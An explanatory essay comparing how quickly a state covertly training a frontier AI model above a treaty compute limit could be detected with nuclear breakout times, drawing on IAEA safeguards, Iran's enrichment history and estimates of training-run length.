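# Detection windows for covert AI training compared with nuclear breakout times

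## What is being compared, and why the starting point matters

Governments that agreed to limit frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models of the day) would want to know how quickly they could catch a signatory that cheated. The cheating state would need time to gather computer chips, house and power them, and train a model. The other signatories would need time to discover the project and then to act. The detection window is the period in which they can still find the project and act before it succeeds.

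Breakout time, a well-known figure in nuclear arms control, is an estimate of how fast a state could make the material for one bomb. Estimates for Iran have ranged from a few weeks to about a year. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) gives the length of a frontier training run as "days to months". The two figures cover different parts of different activities, so although the ranges look similar, which activity finishes first can depend on where one starts counting.

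### A training run above the limit

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes an agreement led by the United States and China. It would prohibit training runs above $10^{24}$ arithmetic operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$. Suppose a state signs the agreement, then moves 1,000 chips from a data center that inspectors know about to a secret building and trains a model there with $10^{25}$ operations, ten times the limit. Could the state finish the run before the other signatories identify the project and stop it?

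A modern AI model is essentially a list of hundreds of billions to trillions of numbers, called weights, that determine how the model behaves. To train it, programmers feed it data, measure how far its output is from the target, and have an automatic procedure adjust the weights slightly, repeating these steps many times. The training run is this continuous computation from start to finish, and it produces the finished weights.

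Engineers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, a count of the arithmetic operations it requires. How long the run takes also depends on the number and speed of the chips. If $C$ is the total computation, $N$ the number of chips and $r$ the useful operations each chip does per second, the run takes $C/(Nr)$ seconds. Nvidia's H100, a data center chip, can do roughly $10^{15}$ useful operations per second in training under favorable assumptions. For the invented state above, the run would take $10^{25}/(1{,}000 \times 10^{15}) = 10^{7}$ seconds, or about 116 days. With 10,000 chips it would take about 12 days.

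Since states own many kinds of chip, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same computing power. The draft agreement also uses this unit, in a rule that nobody may keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s would need about a week to reach $10^{22}$ operations and about two years to reach $10^{24}$, so the cap on chips helps enforce the cap on training. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the power draw of 100,000 H100s at about 130 megawatts, which implies about 1.3 megawatts for 1,000.

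Computation is the natural thing to limit because, as the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* points out, data and algorithms are easy to copy, while chips are physical objects that inspectors can locate and count. Chips resemble uranium in this respect.

### What breakout time measures

Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that bombs and most reactors need. Enrichment raises that share, typically to 4–5% for modern power reactors and around 90% for weapons. Centrifuges, which spin uranium gas at very high speed to separate the isotopes, can produce either. A state with a plant that makes reactor fuel therefore has most of what it needs to make bomb material, which is why outsiders want to inspect the plant.

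States report where their nuclear material is and how much they hold. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) then measure the material, check the layout of the plants and keep them under surveillance. Sites that states have reported are called declared sites. The agency knows much less about undeclared sites. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, describes a process that relies on voluntary tips from national intelligence agencies and the inspectors' own limited information. The agency's concern is with the significant quantity, the approximate amount of material from which it cannot rule out that a bomb could be made. For highly enriched uranium, that is 25 kilograms of uranium-235.

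Samore (2022), in *How Close Is Iran to the Bomb?*, defines breakout time as the time needed to produce enough weapon-grade uranium for one device "once production of weapons-grade uranium begins". This excludes the years spent building the plant, since the centrifuges are already running and the feed material is already in store when the count begins. It also excludes the time needed to turn the uranium into a warhead, which could be as long as two years, according to an Israeli intelligence officer's estimate that Samore cites.

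The IAEA uses "detection time" to mean an estimate of the time *available* for detecting a step toward a bomb. The estimate helps to set how often inspectors visit, but it doesn't measure how long discovery actually takes.

### Breakout and sneak-out are different acts

In a breakout, a state races to make weapon-grade uranium at its declared plants, where inspectors should notice quickly. Samore calls it "sneak-out" when the state makes the material at secret plants instead. (He also describes "creep-out", in which a state openly expands its declared capacity step by step, as Iran did after the United States left the 2015 nuclear deal.) According to the Washington Institute, a think tank, other states would learn of an attempt at declared facilities almost immediately, but would learn of one at undeclared facilities late, "if at all".

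States that cheat have preferred to do it secretly. Acton (2014), in *Who Cares about an Iranian Nuclear Breakout?*, lists six countries that the IAEA had found in violation of their commitments: Iran, Iraq, North Korea, Libya, Romania and Syria. All six hid activities they had a duty to report, and none openly diverted declared material, which Acton attributes to the agency being too good at watching what states declare. The list can only include states that were caught, so we cannot use it to estimate how often hiding works. It does show that these governments did not cheat in the way the breakout scenario assumes. Baker similarly finds that an inspection system designed around declared facilities repeatedly missed undeclared ones, though every one of those weapons programs came to light or ended before it had produced a bomb.

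The same division exists for AI. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) starts from a compute threshold, the amount of computation above which a violation becomes possible. It treats stopping monitored facilities from breaking the rules and finding hidden chips as separate tasks. It makes tracking newly made chips a third task, because an untracked chip can end up in a hidden facility.

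| | Uranium | AI |
|---|---|---|
| At a declared site (breakout) | Enrich an existing stock to weapon grade in inspected centrifuges | Run a forbidden training job on monitored chips |
| At a hidden site (sneak-out) | Build and supply a secret plant, then enrich | Divert chips, equip a secret data center, then train |

The usual comparison uses this table's nuclear figure for a declared site and its AI figure for a hidden one. Breakout time is a useful measure of warning because inspectors should detect a breakout at a declared site quickly. If they notice within days, a one-year breakout time leaves other governments most of a year to respond. Nobody can count on such fast discovery at a hidden data center. A four-month training run there might end before anyone suspects it, or someone might have discovered the project through its chips long before the run began. The length of the run alone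 isn't enough to tell which would happen.

States can also mix the routes. The Washington Institute gives the example of Iran producing low-enriched uranium at a known plant and finishing the job at a smaller, undeclared one. The invented state with its 1,000 chips does something similar. Its training is hidden, but the chips come from a declared data center, where inspectors with a good inventory might miss them within days. (If the same state had bought the chips years before the agreement and never reported them, there would be no gap in the inventory to find.)

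A signatory can also withdraw openly, in which case the notice period would set the minimum warning. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) compares a four-month notice period with those of 86 existing international agreements and places it at the 28th percentile, so most of them require at least four months' notice.

### The timing condition

Four intervals decide whether a secret project finishes first. Start the clock at the first act that outsiders could notice, such as the removal of chips from a declared site. Then let

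- $P$ be the preparation time, from that act to the first step of the training run;
- $T$ be the length of the training run;
- $D$ be the discovery lag, from that same first act until another state or an inspectorate identifies the project with confidence;
- $R$ be the response lag, from confident discovery to a consequence that stops or punishes the project.

The project finishes first if

$$P + T < D + R.$$

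In words: preparing and training must together take less time than discovering and responding.

Suppose the invented state needs 12 months to equip its building and 4 months to train. Another government becomes confident of what is happening 9 months after the chips disappear and needs 5 more months to act. Since $P + T = 16$ and $D + R = 14$, the project is stopped two months before training would finish.

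Now suppose an analyst measures the state's time from the first step of training, because people usually quote the length of the run, but leaves the discovery lag at 14 months. The project then takes 4 months and seems to finish ten months before discovery. This margin appears only because the analyst has left out a year of preparation while still counting a discovery lag that began during that year.

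Starting at the first step of training is perfectly legitimate if both sides move together. Subtracting $P$ from each gives

$$T < (D - P) + R.$$

In the example, $D - P$ is $-3$, meaning the other government knew three months before training began. Its response arrives two months into a four-month run, so it fails by two months, as before.

An analyst can also make the opposite mistake and count too much time as preparation. If the state had built its data center openly, under the agreement, and then used it for a forbidden run, the years of construction would not belong in $P$, because nothing about them pointed to a violation. $P$ might then be close to zero, and including the construction would make the state look far slower than it is.

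The first noticeable act depends partly on the agreement. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, 1,000 chips in an unmonitored building are a violation even before anybody switches them on. If an agreement restricted only training, the same building could pass for an ordinary business, and other states would have to work out what it was for. Rules about chips can therefore shorten $D$ by making an earlier act suspicious, even if satellites and spies get no better.

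A training run meets the condition if it ends before the consequences arrive, but the project may still not be worthwhile. The finished weights may need testing and further work before they bring any advantage, much as 25 kilograms of uranium must still be made into a weapon.

### Why the question is live

Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals, most from 2025, that specify how states would enforce or verify an AI agreement. States do not yet have all the technical means to do this. Harack, Trager and colleagues judge in *Verification for International AI Governance* that states cannot currently verify rules on data-center computation but probably could within a few years if they made a serious effort.

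In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta signed a statement titled "Pacing the Frontier", according to The Standard's *Tech employees call for US backed global effort to manage risks*. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) soon counted more than 1,200. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in Fortune, 2026), where automated development means AI systems doing the work of building their successors. They wanted the means to slow development, not an immediate slowdown. Those means would have to include a way to check on rivals, since each company and country fears being the only one to slow down.

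In the newest work on the subject, *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) models a response window that shrinks during a pause in AI development. The pause resembles Plan A, a scenario by the AI Futures Project in which the United States and China halt frontier development for five years and allow training only in audited clusters. The response window is the time a country has to act on a rival's secret advance. It equals the rival's catch-up time minus the delay in putting a response into effect. Chips keep accumulating during the pause, so a country that cheats later can catch up faster. In Gan's example, a country that starts six months behind would need 12 months to catch the halted leader if it cheated at the outset, but only 5.7 months if it waited two years. In the model, voluntary cooperation stops being sustainable after about 19 months.

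These figures come from an illustrative calibration with assumed national payoffs, and catch-up time includes research as well as training, so it differs from $T$. But the same mechanism applies to $T$, because more chips shorten the training run. Unless discovery or response speeds up to match, a project that would have failed in the first year of an agreement could succeed in the third.

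## How nuclear breakout time is calculated

Breakout time is the enrichment work a state still has to do, divided by the work its centrifuges can do in a year. The length of a training run is calculated the same way, by dividing the total computation by the chips' combined speed. With uranium, though, the remaining work depends heavily on how enriched the state's stock already is. That is the main reason US estimates of Iran's breakout time fell from a year to about a week in the four years after the United States left the 2015 nuclear deal.

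### How much material

The target is one significant quantity, which for highly enriched uranium is 25 kilograms of uranium-235. The IAEA classifies uranium as highly enriched if it contains at least 20% uranium-235. At 90% enrichment, one significant quantity is 25/0.9 = 27.8 kilograms of uranium.

The IAEA's significant quantity is a rough figure. It includes an allowance for the material a state would lose while converting and machining it, and the IAEA cautions against confusing it with a critical mass (the smallest amount that can sustain a chain reaction). Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, adds that people often mistake it for the minimum a bomb requires. For plutonium, the US Department of Energy uses 4 kilograms where the IAEA uses 8, because the department makes different assumptions about the adversary.

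Moore points out that if the IAEA also lowered its figure to 4 kilograms, it would have to inspect about twice as often, which an underfunded agency can't easily afford. Similarly, a state whose design needs half as much uranium needs half as long to enrich it, so any breakout estimate depends on a convention about how much material a bomb takes.

### How much work

An enrichment plant takes in uranium, called the feed, and splits it into a more enriched product and a depleted waste, which engineers call the tails. Let $F$, $P$ and $W$ be the masses of feed, product and tails, and let $x_F$, $x_P$ and $x_W$ be the share of uranium-235 in each. No uranium disappears, so

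$$F = P + W, \qquad F x_F = P x_P + W x_W,$$

and the feed needed for each kilogram of product is

$$\frac{F}{P} = \frac{x_P - x_W}{x_F - x_W}.$$

Engineers measure the effort in separative work units. The number of units is

$$S = P\,V(x_P) + W\,V(x_W) - F\,V(x_F), \qquad V(x) = (2x-1)\ln\frac{x}{1-x}.$$

The function $V$ is zero for an even mixture of the two isotopes and rises as the mixture approaches purity in either one. The formula therefore measures how much more separated the isotopes are after enrichment than before. It includes the tails as well as the product, because removing uranium-235 from the waste also separates the isotopes.

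With $n$ centrifuges that each do $s$ units a year, the breakout time in years is $S/(ns)$.

Suppose a state starts from natural uranium (0.711% uranium-235) and leaves tails of 0.3%. Each kilogram of 90% product then needs 218.25 kilograms of feed and leaves 217.25 kilograms of tails. The work per kilogram is

$$1.758 + 217.25 \times 5.7713 - 218.25 \times 4.8689 \approx 192.9 \text{ units},$$

which comes to about 5,360 units for 27.8 kilograms. Give the state 5,060 centrifuges that do 0.9 units a year each, which is close to the fleet of first-generation machines that the 2015 deal let Iran use for enrichment. They do 4,554 units a year between them, so the job takes about 14 months.

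Now suppose the state starts from uranium that is already at 60%, and accepts tails of 20% because it is in a hurry. Each kilogram of product needs only 1.75 kilograms of feed, and the work per kilogram is

$$1.758 + 0.75 \times 0.832 - 1.75 \times 0.081 \approx 2.24 \text{ units}.$$

One significant quantity takes about 62 units, which the 5,060 old centrifuges would complete in five days. A single cascade (a set of centrifuges piped together so that each passes its gas to the next) of 170 modern machines, each providing 5 units a year, could do the same work in about 27 days.

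The table adds two intermediate starting points. Each row uses a tails assay that would suit a state in a hurry with that kind of feed.

| Starting material | Tails | Uranium fed in | Work for 25 kg of uranium-235 at 90% | Time on the 5,060 centrifuges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural, 0.711% | 0.3% | 6,060 kg | 5,360 units | 14 months |
| Reactor fuel, 3.67% | 0.711% | 838 kg | 1,460 units | 3.8 months |
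| Research reactor fuel, 20% | 5% | 157 kg | 261 units | 3 weeks |
| Near weapon grade, 60% | 20% | 49 kg | 62 units | 5 days |

The percentages are misleading here, because 60% sounds like two-thirds of the way to 90%. It helps to look at what the plant has to remove. In natural uranium, each kilogram of uranium-235 comes with about 140 kilograms of uranium-238. At 3.67% it comes with 26 kilograms, at 20% with 4, and at 60% with two-thirds of a kilogram. Making the 49 kilograms of 60% uranium in the last row from natural uranium takes about 6,100 units, so roughly 99% of the work is over before the final step begins. (The total exceeds 5,360 because the final step leaves a lot of uranium-235 in its rich tails. A state with more time would recycle them.)

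A state that continues training an existing AI model has a loose counterpart to the starting stock, because some of the work is already done.

The choice of tails affects breakout time less than the starting stock does. If the state in the first row has plenty of natural uranium, it can leave 0.4% in the waste instead of 0.3%, which takes a third more feed but cuts the time from about 14 months to 12.5. Real plants would be slower than these figures. The formula assumes that every machine runs continuously at its rated output in an arrangement suited to the job, but operators may have to repipe their cascades first.

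### How the 2015 deal bought a year

The 2015 deal between Iran and six other countries limited both terms of the division by capping Iran's centrifuges and its stock of enriched uranium. The stock could not exceed 300 kilograms of uranium hexafluoride (the gas that centrifuges spin) enriched to 3.67%. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026), the negotiators meant these limits to ensure that, for at least ten years, Iran would need at least one year to produce enough material for one bomb using its declared plants.

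The formula gives a result close to that year. Three hundred kilograms of the gas contain about 203 kilograms of uranium, of which about 7.4 kilograms is uranium-235, less than a third of a significant quantity. If Iran had fed in this stock first and made up the rest from natural uranium, both with 0.3% tails, it would have needed about 4,415 units of work. The 5,060 centrifuges would have taken 11.6 months to do that work.

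The cap on the stockpile accounted for much of this. With four times as much 3.67% uranium and the same centrifuges, Iran would have been in the table's second row, less than four months from having enough material for a bomb. The number of centrifuges is therefore of little use for estimating breakout time unless the state's stockpile of enriched uranium is also known.

### The estimates for Iran

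Before the deal, US officials estimated Iran's breakout time at two to three months. The formula gives a similar figure, 1.9 months, for a state with ample reactor-grade uranium and twice as many centrifuges as in the table. Under the deal, their estimate rose to a year or more.

The United States left the deal in May 2018. From July 2019 the IAEA found Iran exceeding the limits, and as the stock grew larger and more enriched, the estimates dropped. In March 2022 a State Department official said that Iran would need as little as one week. Secretary of State Antony Blinken spoke of one or two weeks in July 2024. In May 2025 the Defense Intelligence Agency judged that it would take "probably less than one week". (These officials did not publish their calculations, so we can't say whether the differences reflect changes in Iran or in the assumptions.)

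The Institute for Science and International Security, a research group led by the former UN inspector David Albright, scores the overall threat from Iran out of 180 points. In one assessment, the total was 157, and short breakout time contributed 30 points, more than any other component.

State Department officials told the Congressional Research Service that returning to the deal would have lengthened Iran's breakout time, but not to a full year, because Iran had learned from running more sophisticated centrifuges. Engineers keep such knowledge even after a state ships its uranium abroad and dismantles its centrifuges. Eric Brewer, a former US intelligence official, similarly said in 2021 that without that experience, Iran would probably have used less efficient machines in a breakout.

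By 2025, Iran's stock of enriched uranium alone had made breakout estimates very short. Fortune (2025) reported that the IAEA put Iran's 60% uranium at 274.8 kilograms in its February report and at 408.6 kilograms as of May 17. The increase was enough feed for more than two further bombs. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) gave 440.9 kilograms as of June 13, the day Israel began its air strikes. This last figure is partly an estimate, based on what Iran had reported, what inspectors verified up to June 12 and, as Euronews (2025) noted, calculations from the plants' past operation.

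With 20% tails, 440.9 kilograms would yield about nine significant quantities. Counting all the uranium-235 in the stock gives ten and a half. The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, usually gives the figure as ten bombs.

### What the strikes changed

The attacks, which the United States later joined, lasted until June 24 (IAEA, 2025). The IAEA stopped all its inspections in Iran for safety reasons when the attacks began. The attacks destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants then known to be operating but, as far as anyone outside Iran knows, did not destroy the uranium enriched to 60%.

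The strikes removed most of Iran's known centrifuge capacity but left its uranium stock. Breakout time in the strict sense now has no clear value, because it assumes working plants at known sites. The Congressional Research Service calls the state of the program unclear and gives no breakout estimate for the period since the strikes. But Iran would need to rebuild, or have hidden, only a little capacity to enrich the remaining stock to weapons grade. The cascade of 170 modern machines, which would fit in a modest building, could enrich enough of the 60% uranium for one significant quantity in about a month and the whole stock in about eight.

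US intelligence agencies have instead estimated how long Iran would need to build a finished bomb. Three anonymous sources described these estimates to Reuters, according to Ynetnews' *Despite war, Iran could still build nuclear weapon within a year*. Before June 2025, the agencies thought Iran could enrich the material and build a weapon in about three to six months. After the strikes, they thought it would take about nine months to a year. The United States and Israel attacked again on February 28, 2026, and President Trump listed preventing an Iranian nuclear weapon among the aims, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Military Operations Against Iran's Missile and Nuclear Programs* (2026). Two months into that war, the agencies' estimate was still about nine months to a year.

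One reason is that the new campaign concentrated on conventional military targets. Brewer, now at the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an arms control think tank, said another is that the uranium is probably in underground sites too deep for US munitions to reach.

In November 2026 the location of Iran's enriched uranium was still unverified. Grossi had said in June that the "widespread impression" was that it remained near Isfahan, where Iran kept it before the war, according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can't confirm Iran hasn't diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*. Iran's foreign minister had said in March that it lay under rubble and that Iran had no plan to recover it. US and Iranian officials both said during 2026 that Iran had not resumed enrichment. These statements are not verification, and Grossi wrote in his report of November 13 that the agency could not rule out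 that Iran had diverted nuclear material. Inspectors had recently been able to visit only one facility, the Bushehr power plant, in September, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*.

### From material to weapon

At the end of a breakout the enriched uranium is still a gas. Someone then has to turn it into metal, cast and machine the metal into a core, and surround the core with explosives that compress it evenly enough to start a chain reaction.

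Estimates of how long Iran would need for this differ a good deal:

| Estimate | Time | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| US intelligence, 2015 | 1 year | Building the weapon, without making the material |
| State Department official, April 2022 | About 1 year | The same, by Iran's "fastest reasonable path" |
| General Mark Milley, March 2023 | "Several months" | Producing an actual weapon |
| US intelligence, before June 2025 | 3 to 6 months | Material and weapon together |
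| US intelligence, after June 2025 | 9 months to 1 year | Material and weapon together |

The Israeli intelligence officer whom Samore cites estimated up to two years. Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, didn't explain his assumptions, and the estimates in the last two rows come from anonymous accounts. The estimates probably differ partly because people disagree about what counts as a weapon. The Congressional Research Service's own discussion concerns a device fit for an explosive test, which is easier to make than a warhead that survives a missile flight.

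How much Iran knows about building a weapon is also uncertain. According to US intelligence, Iran halted its weapons program in 2003. The Congressional Research Service takes IAEA reports to mean that Iran still lacks a workable design and a suitable detonation system, and may have too little experience with uranium metal. Israel has since killed several of Iran's leading nuclear scientists. Albright told Reuters that the killings made it less certain that an Iranian bomb would work as intended, because strikes can eliminate practical expertise even if the underlying knowledge survives.

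Comparing these figures with breakout times requires knowing whether a country would make the material and build the weapon at the same time or one after the other. The 2015 estimate assumed that Iran could do both at once, so a year for each gave a total of about a year. By 2022, Iran needed only a week to make the material but still about a year to build the weapon. By this reckoning, the total was still about a year, so the much shorter breakout time barely changed how soon Iran could have a bomb.

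The order in which a country completes these steps could greatly change how much warning others get. Allison and Herzog (2025) explain in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* that enrichment needs large plants or leaves emissions that outsiders can detect, whereas weapon builders can work in small laboratories. Monitoring has therefore long focused on the material. If Iran had quietly finished the rest of the weapon before enriching the uranium, the first unmistakable sign would have come about a week before it had the material and perhaps a few weeks before it had a bomb.

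### How often inspectors need to look

The IAEA planned its inspections around this worst case. Its conversion time is how long a state would need to turn a given material into the metal parts of a bomb. The IAEA assumes that the state already has the necessary facilities, has rehearsed the process with substitute materials, and has built and tested all the non-nuclear components. It excludes the time needed to move the material to the workshop and assemble the device.

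In its 2001 glossary, the IAEA said that the longest acceptable delay between a diversion and its detection should roughly match the conversion time. It then set a timeliness goal for each type of material, and these goals determine how often inspectors visit.

| Material | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same, as oxide or another compound | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
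| The same, inside irradiated reactor fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Uranium below 20%, including natural uranium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

The goals match conversion times only loosely, and the gap favors a cheater because every goal is at or beyond the slow end of the conversion time. Under the IAEA's assumptions, a state that took enriched metal the day after an inspection could finish making bomb parts well before the next one. The agency also allows longer intervals between inspections in countries where it has concluded there is no undeclared nuclear material or activity.

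Inspectors can also miss a diversion during a visit. Under the 2001 glossary, inspectors who check a sample of the material plan for a 90% chance of detecting a missing significant quantity at the "high" level of assurance and a 20% chance at the "low" level. They keep the chance of a false alarm at 5% or less. The timeliness goals apply only to abrupt diversions, in which a state removes a significant quantity at once. If a state takes a little at a time, inspectors have to find the loss by accounting for the material over a longer period.

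Iran's 60% uranium was a gas, so it belongs in the second row. It is highly enriched by the IAEA's definition, and about 42 kilograms of it contain a significant quantity without further enrichment. The Los Angeles Times' *U.N. nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended* (2026) gives one month as the normal interval for verifying it. When breakout time fell below a week, even perfect monthly inspections could have missed an entire breakout. Inspectors were in Iranian facilities almost daily before June 2025, as The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* notes, and this made the short breakout time tolerable. By November 2026 they had not verified the stock for 17 months.

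A gap in inspections is difficult to make up for. The IAEA (2025) warned that the longer it could not verify Iran's inventories, the greater the risk that it could give no assurance about them. Inspectors who return will need to establish both how much material there is and where it went while they were away.

The reasoning behind the goals also applies to declared data centers. Inspectors would set the time between inspections based on how quickly the chips could complete a forbidden training run. A given run takes a tenth as long on 10,000 chips as on 1,000, so they would have to inspect the larger facility about ten times as often. Nuclear inspectors similarly check enriched uranium more often than natural uranium.

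### Does breakout time measure the wrong thing?

All these estimates assume that Iran would use its declared plants. The US government thought that Iran was more likely to make bomb material at covert ones, according to the Congressional Research Service, which concludes that the one-year estimate "did not completely measure" Iran's potential to build a bomb. It is unclear whether the US government still thinks so, and neither it nor the IAEA has publicly described evidence of covert production. Acton's list of states that hid their violations instead of rushing to make bomb material at declared sites also suggests that covert production is more likely.

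Allison and Herzog suggest an explanation based on the work of political scientist Vipin Narang, who expects states to race openly when they care more about getting the bomb than about being detected, and to hide when they think they can escape notice. So the better the inspections at declared sites, the less often a breakout should be attractive.

Those who used breakout time in the negotiations made a modest claim for it. A State Department official told the Congressional Research Service in 2021 that it was "a useful metric to help quantify" US goals and a framework for negotiating technical limits on enrichment. Negotiators probably wanted such a number because both sides could calculate it from quantities that inspectors could check, and could see at once how trading some centrifuges for some uranium would change it. Nobody can calculate the equivalent for a secret plant without knowing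 its size.

The United States relied on other means to address the secret route. IAEA and US officials said before and after the deal took effect that they were confident of detecting an Iranian breakout attempt at either declared or secret facilities. That claim concerns the abilities of inspectors and intelligence agencies, and a long breakout time at the declared plants is not evidence for it.

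Still, limits on declared sites constrain hidden ones, because the work a secret plant has to do depends on how enriched its starting uranium is. A plant that can take 60% enriched uranium from a declared store needs 62 units of work to make enough material for a bomb. Starting from natural uranium takes 5,360 units, so the plant would have to be about 86 times as large to finish in the same time. The 2015 deal kept the declared stock small and barely enriched, so a secret plant fed from it would have been slower, or larger and easier to find.

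The limits would constrain a state much less if it had its own undeclared supply of natural uranium and a large secret enrichment plant. Other governments could learn almost nothing from the deal's one-year figure about how long such a state would need to break out, or how long they had to find the plant.

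## How long a frontier training run takes

The length of the training run, $T$, is the easiest of the four intervals in the timing condition to estimate. The largest run with a public estimate lasted roughly three to five months. That figure reflects companies racing each other, though, and a state training in secret might choose a shorter or longer run.

### From operations to days

In the earlier formula, $T = C/(Nr)$, each chip's useful speed $r$ is its peak speed $p$ multiplied by its utilization $u$, the share of the peak that training actually achieves:

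$$T = \frac{C}{N\,p\,u}.$$

Utilization is well below 100% because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other.

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the computation behind AI models, estimates that Grok 4 took about $5 \times 10^{26}$ operations. Elon Musk's company xAI released that model in 2025, and in September 2026 it was still the largest training run known to Epoch. (Companies don't have to publish these figures, so larger runs may well exist.) Suppose a developer repeats the run on 100,000 H100s, each with a peak of about $10^{15}$ operations per second, at 40% utilization. It would take

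$$\frac{5 \times 10^{26}}{100{,}000 \times 10^{15} \times 0.4} = 1.25 \times 10^{7} \text{ seconds},$$

or about 145 days.

Epoch AI also estimates that Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours to train, or about 102 days on 100,000 H100s. This figure and the 145-day estimate both rest largely on xAI's public statements, which Epoch describes as often vague, so the gap between them isn't surprising.

Engineering choices can change the answer by more than that. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes a utilization of 15–35% for main training runs on the H800, a chip with the H100's peak speed but slower memory and connections. At 20% utilization, the 145-day run would take 290 days. An H100 works about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so switching to 8-bit would cut the run to 72 days if utilization stayed the same.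 The invented state with 1,000 chips needed 116 days for its $10^{25}$ operations because that calculation assumed $10^{15}$ *useful* operations per second, which an H100 can reach only with 8-bit numbers. Under the assumptions used here, it would need 290 days.

GPT-4's training run provides a check on the assumption of 40% utilization. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, leaked data suggest that OpenAI trained the model on around 25,000 A100s, an older Nvidia chip, for 90 to 100 days. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) gives an Epoch estimate of $2.1 \times 10^{25}$ operations for the run. An A100's peak is about $3.1 \times 10^{14}$ operations per second, so these figures imply a utilization of about a third. Assuming 40% is therefore somewhat favorable to the developer but not unreasonable.

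Larger training runs don't have to take longer. An Epoch researcher told Transformer that a run of $10^{27}$ operations would need at least 200,000 chips. That is twice Grok 4's computation on twice the chips in the example, so it would also last 145 days. Runs get longer only when developers increase computation faster than they add or improve chips.

### How long companies train

Frontier training runs have been getting longer, though slowly. Epoch AI examined the 38 language models released since 2020 that were among the five largest by training compute at release and whose training time it could estimate. Their training times grew by a factor of about 1.4 a year (90% confidence interval 1.3 to 1.5), or doubled roughly every two years. Epoch AI found slower growth, a factor of 1.2 a year, across all notable models since 2010, excluding models fine-tuned from earlier ones.

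Computation per frontier run has grown much faster than run length, by a factor of about 5 a year since 2020. If longer runs contributed a factor of 1.4, more and better chips contributed the remaining factor of about 3.6. Companies have built larger models mostly by buying more computing power, rather than by training for longer.

Epoch AI also estimates that training runs longer than 8.6 months are not worthwhile for a company, with an interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months. On the current trend, frontier runs would reach that length around May 2027, with an interval of August 2025 to September 2029. If run length grows 1.4 times a year until then, a frontier run would take about seven months in late 2026. This figure is extrapolated from a fitted line, and most known runs are shorter.

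### Why they don't train for years

The 8.6 months come from an argument by Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*. Suppose a developer wants to get as much computation as possible for its money by a fixed deadline. If it trains for $L$ years, it has to buy its chips $L$ years before the deadline. Chips improve at a continuous rate $g$ a year, so each dollar buys only $e^{-gL}$ times the speed it would buy at the deadline. The total computation is speed multiplied by time, so it is proportional to

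$$L\,e^{-gL}.$$

The derivative with respect to $L$ is $e^{-gL}(1 - gL)$, which is zero when $L = 1/g$. Starting a month earlier gives the developer another month of computation, but the whole run then uses slightly worse chips. For runs longer than $1/g$, the developer loses more computation from the worse chips than it gains from the extra month.

Better algorithms strengthen the case for waiting, because a later run can use a better recipe, and so do growing budgets. Their growth rates simply add to $g$. Epoch's newer estimates are that chips deliver 1.35 times more computation per dollar each year and that algorithms become 3 times more efficient. The longest worthwhile run is then

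$$\frac{1}{\ln 1.35 + \ln 3} = \frac{1}{0.30 + 1.10} \approx 0.71 \text{ years},$$

or 8.6 months. Other assumptions about what improves give quite different limits. In the table, the newer figures for chips alone and for chips added during the run apply the recent growth rates to the formulas of Sevilla and colleagues.

| What improves while the developer waits | Limit with 2022 growth rates | Limit with newer growth rates |
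|---|---|---|
| Chips | 3.6 years | 3.3 years |
| Chips and algorithms | 1.2 years | 8.6 months |
| Chips, algorithms and budgets | 6.5 months | 4.5 months |
| The same, adding new chips during the run | 10.2 months | About 6 months |

Epoch leaves budgets out of its main estimate because it thinks developers can add newly bought chips partway through a run. A case that Sevilla and colleagues added in May 2026, shown in the last row of the table, suggests that growing budgets shorten the limit even when developers do this. Most of the computation in such a run happens late, on the newest chips, but the training recipe is fixed at the start. Starting a little later therefore sacrifices little computation and allows a better recipe. So 8.6 months may be somewhat high, even if the model's other assumptions hold.

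Past training runs don't fit the model's account of how developers decide. In the years up to 2023, developers trained on chips that were on average about two and a half years old, which makes little sense if they were timing their runs to get the best hardware. New generations of chips arrive only every year or two, so a developer who waits three months will usually find the same chips on sale. A company can also reuse its chips after a run or rent them, which makes it cheaper to use many chips briefly than the model assumes. Sevilla and colleagues acknowledge that the model does not apply to a developer renting a small part of the available capacity.

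The limits have proved more accurate than the reasoning behind them. The longest run on record up to 2023 lasted about six months, which is within all but the tightest limits. But companies probably stop training for the simpler reason that a late model loses customers. Epoch AI thinks, for example, that market pressure led OpenAI to do less further training on GPT-5 than it could have. A limit of about a year therefore seems a fair guide for companies in a race, but a much weaker one for anyone outside it.

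### Why a covert developer might train for longer

A state that has hidden some chips and can't safely buy more gains nothing by waiting for better hardware. Each extra month of training adds the same amount of computation. If an agreement slows research, there are also fewer new algorithms to wait for. The same formula that gives a training run of less than a year for companies can then give one of more than two years for a cheater.

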